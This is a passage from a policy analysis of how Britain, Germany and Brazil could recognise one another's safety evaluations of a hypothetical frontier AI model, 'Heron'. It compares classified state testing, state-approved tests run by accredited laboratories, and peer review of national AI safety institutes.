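A foreign authority would see little gain in independence. The centres do not need the developers' money, but they do need money from the defence department, which includes the NSA. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be checking its own sponsor's work. Under the rules for accreditation bodies, a link like this would at least call for safeguards. The centres could well catch technical errors, and American officials could read their criticism, but foreign officials still could not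 see the benchmark, the result or any disagreement about either.

The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, shows why outsiders might be wary. It would create a research centre for the Commerce Department to improve AI measurement, develop the methods behind international standards and "ensure U.S. companies remain the trusted source for global AI solutions". A foreign regulator would hesitate to accept that centre's favourable report on an American model.

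Foreigners would probably gain more from the other half of the October proposal, under which NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. No such criteria currently exist. A Canadian power company or a British bank could use them to see whether it had any chance of qualifying.

### A model in three countries

None of these arrangements was designed to help foreign authorities judge a frontier model. Suppose an American company wants to sell a new model, Heron, to hospitals in Britain, Germany and Brazil. Each government wants to know whether Heron could attack a company network and whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. British testers examine it first, and the British government could divide the work in three ways.

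#### The state tests only classified subjects

UK AISI could test only subjects that need classified knowledge, such as nuclear weapons, and leave tests of hacking ability to a private laboratory with UKAS accreditation. The laboratory would report, for example, that Heron completed a simulated attack in 12 of 20 runs, and describe the test conditions.

Brazil could use the laboratory's report fairly easily if its accreditation body has signed the recognition arrangement for testing and its regulator accepts reports on that basis. Germany would find it harder because EU law does not automatically recognise British accreditation. The European Commission, which supervises such models, could still consider the report as evidence.

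Brazil would find it hard to rely on the nuclear finding, because it might receive only one sentence stating that the institute had no serious concern, without supporting evidence. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, suggests a partial remedy borrowed from export controls. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. If Britain published its threshold in words, Brazil would at least know what question the institute had answered. This is easier for hacking than for nuclear weapons, where a precise threshold could itself reveal a secret.

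The governments would also have to agree on which subjects to classify. The United States classifies its main benchmark for hacking, while the British institute publishes many of its hacking results. A private laboratory might accidentally discover something sensitive, for instance if Heron found an unknown flaw in hospital equipment. The laboratory would need a rule for when to stop and hand the work to the institute. A government could also classify a subject to hide an awkward result.

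Heron's developer could block this arrangement by refusing to give the laboratory access, unless Parliament made the tests compulsory. The US government could block it too. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists as unknown whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Even if the framework does not stop them, export controls could keep Heron from both the institute and the laboratory. According to De Mooy, the June export order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

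UKAS would have to accredit a laboratory for a named hacking test, which it could do under ISO/IEC 17025 as it stands. A legal right to recognition in Germany would require both an agreement between Britain and the EU on accreditation and an amendment to the EU AI Act giving accredited laboratories a formal role in assessing general-purpose models.

#### The state approves the method

Britain could instead follow the model of the encryption programme. A government office would write the hacking test, specifying the kinds of task, the harness, the computing budget, the number of runs and how to score cheating. Accredited laboratories would run the test, and the office would review their reports. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, many countries already accept one another's state certificates for security products, which are based on laboratory tests.

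This would give foreign authorities the most to recognise, because they could read the method before deciding whether to use it. They could also set their own limits. Heron succeeded in 60% of its 20 runs. Leaving aside the uncertainty of that score, if Britain's limit were 70% and Brazil's 50%, hospitals in Britain could buy the model and those in Brazil could not, based on the same report. If Britain and the EU approved the method jointly, as the United States and Canada do for encryption, one report could serve all three countries.

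To stop developers from training their models on the test, the office could publish the method but keep the tasks secret, and give the laboratories new tasks for each model. Foreign authorities could see the tasks once the office had retired them, but would have to trust the current ones or examine them in confidence.

Heron's result would also apply only to the approved test. A laboratory could follow every instruction and still miss an attack that a more inventive tester would have found. The office could require several days of free experimentation after the fixed test, with the results in a separate section of the report.

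Updates would be harder to handle than they are for encryption modules. Under FIPS 140-3, a module loses its validation if any change to it is not validated or revalidated. To save work, the programme has a separate category for modules with less than 30% security changes. No such percentage makes sense for a model, because a short period of extra training could change Heron's skill at hacking without altering its software. The office would probably have to require the automated part of the test for every new version, and the rest when the score moved by more than an agreed amount.

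The approving office could block this arrangement by working slowly, and any government could block joint approval by insisting on its own method. Developers could refuse to take part if the test were voluntary. Britain would need an Act of Parliament to make it compulsory. The EU would need less, because the AI Act already lets the Commission set rules for how it evaluates models and selects independent experts, and the Commission could write the method into those rules. The United States would most likely need a new law, since the White House order provides only for voluntary testing.

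#### States evaluate each other's institutes

In this arrangement, UK AISI would do all the testing, and other governments would examine UK AISI. A team from Japan, Singapore and the EU's AI Office might spend a week there, reading its records, questioning its staff and watching a test. National measurement institutes have done something similar since 1999 under the CIPM arrangement.

The visitors would not need access to Heron, because the institute could demonstrate its methods on an open-weight model and the visitors' own institutes could run the same tasks at home. If, to use invented figures, Singapore got the model through 20 steps of a simulated attack and Britain got it through only 12, the British testers would need to explain the difference. The team could also check things that test scores don't show, such as whether a minister can withhold a report.

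Recognition would cover the institute's competence and its unclassified findings. Peer evaluation could also give outsiders a little evidence about classified work. Specialists with security clearance from an allied country could inspect the nuclear tests and say publicly that they had found no serious fault. Germany might accept this, but Brazil would have more reason to doubt it, because the specialists would come from a government that shares intelligence with Britain and might have the same blind spots or interests.

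The institutes would have the same incentive to be lenient as accreditation bodies do, and could draw evaluators from far fewer organisations. Publishing the comparisons under each institute's name would help, as it does for measurement institutes.

Any institute could refuse to take part. The American centre would have to let foreign evaluators see how it works, although its mandate includes resisting foreign regulation it considers burdensome. Developers could also object, because the records contain their secrets. The institutes might be able to sign the arrangement themselves, without a treaty, but they would probably have to renegotiate their confidentiality agreements with developers and get permission under their countries' secrecy laws. The Commission would not need a change in EU law to use a British finding as a reason to open its own investigation.

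### What each country would get

| Arrangement | Britain | Germany | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tests only classified subjects | Both findings | The hacking report, if the Commission chooses to use it; perhaps a confidential briefing on the nuclear tests | The hacking report, if its regulator accepts accredited reports; the nuclear finding on trust |
| State approves the method | A report to compare with the British limit | The same report, if the Commission adopts the method | The same report, to compare with a Brazilian limit |
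| States evaluate each other's institutes | Its own institute's findings, with an outside check | Unclassified findings from an institute that the EU has helped to examine | Unclassified findings, if the evaluators publish their report |

Countries could also combine these arrangements. Accredited laboratories could run an approved hacking test on Heron, UK AISI could do the nuclear tests, and other states could evaluate UK AISI. Britain could begin with this peer evaluation, because it needs no new law and no agreement on a pass mark. The approved test would take longer to set up but would help Brazil more, since a Brazilian regulator could read the method and apply its own limit without belonging to an alliance. Brazil would still have to trust Britain and its allies on the nuclear results or keep Heron out of its hospitals.
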